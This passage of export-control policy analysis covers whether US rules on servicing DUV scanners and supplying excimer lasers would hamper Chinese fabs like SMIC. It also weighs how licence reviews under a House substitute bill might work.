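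Parts are the more serious problem for a Chinese fab. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which eventually wears out. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply the replacements. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether the two companies could still deliver them if ASML's engineers could not work on the machine. The House substitute seems clearer for the fabs it covers, because it restricts all supplies to them, including components with any controlled American content or an American-made chip. For other Chinese fabs, the supply of lasers depends on whether officials add light sources to the country-wide list, which the substitute asks them to consider. Beijing RSLaser might offer a Chinese replacement, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry.

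The October 2022 rules led American toolmakers to stop all servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, both on site and remote, according to McGuire. SMIC went on to make the Kirin 9000s and then the more advanced N+3 chips, probably with many American etching, deposition and inspection tools still in its lines. This is good evidence that such a fab can run for at least a year without its American suppliers' engineers. It is weaker evidence about scanners, which are harder to maintain and which ASML kept servicing throughout. SMIC may also have replaced some American machines with Japanese ones, which it could no longer do if Japan adopted the same controls.

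A loss of service would more likely reduce output than halt it suddenly, because a fab could take parts from one scanner to repair another. Advanced production would suffer first. A scanner that drifted out of adjustment might still be good enough for 28 nm while its overlay errors ruined 7 nm wafers, and advanced yields are already only about 40 per cent, against a usual 80, according to unnamed industry insiders in the Hindustan Times.

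With a licence requirement instead of a ban, much would depend on how officials judged applications. The House substitute sets no explicit review policy for servicing, but it requires an annual certification that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that servicing faces the same presumption of denial as exports, or only that the United States and its allies use the same rule. To approve service for 28 nm lines and refuse it for 7 nm ones, officials would need to know what each line made and trust the fab not to divert spare parts, since a laser delivered for a scanner on a 28 nm line also fits the same model on a 7 nm line.
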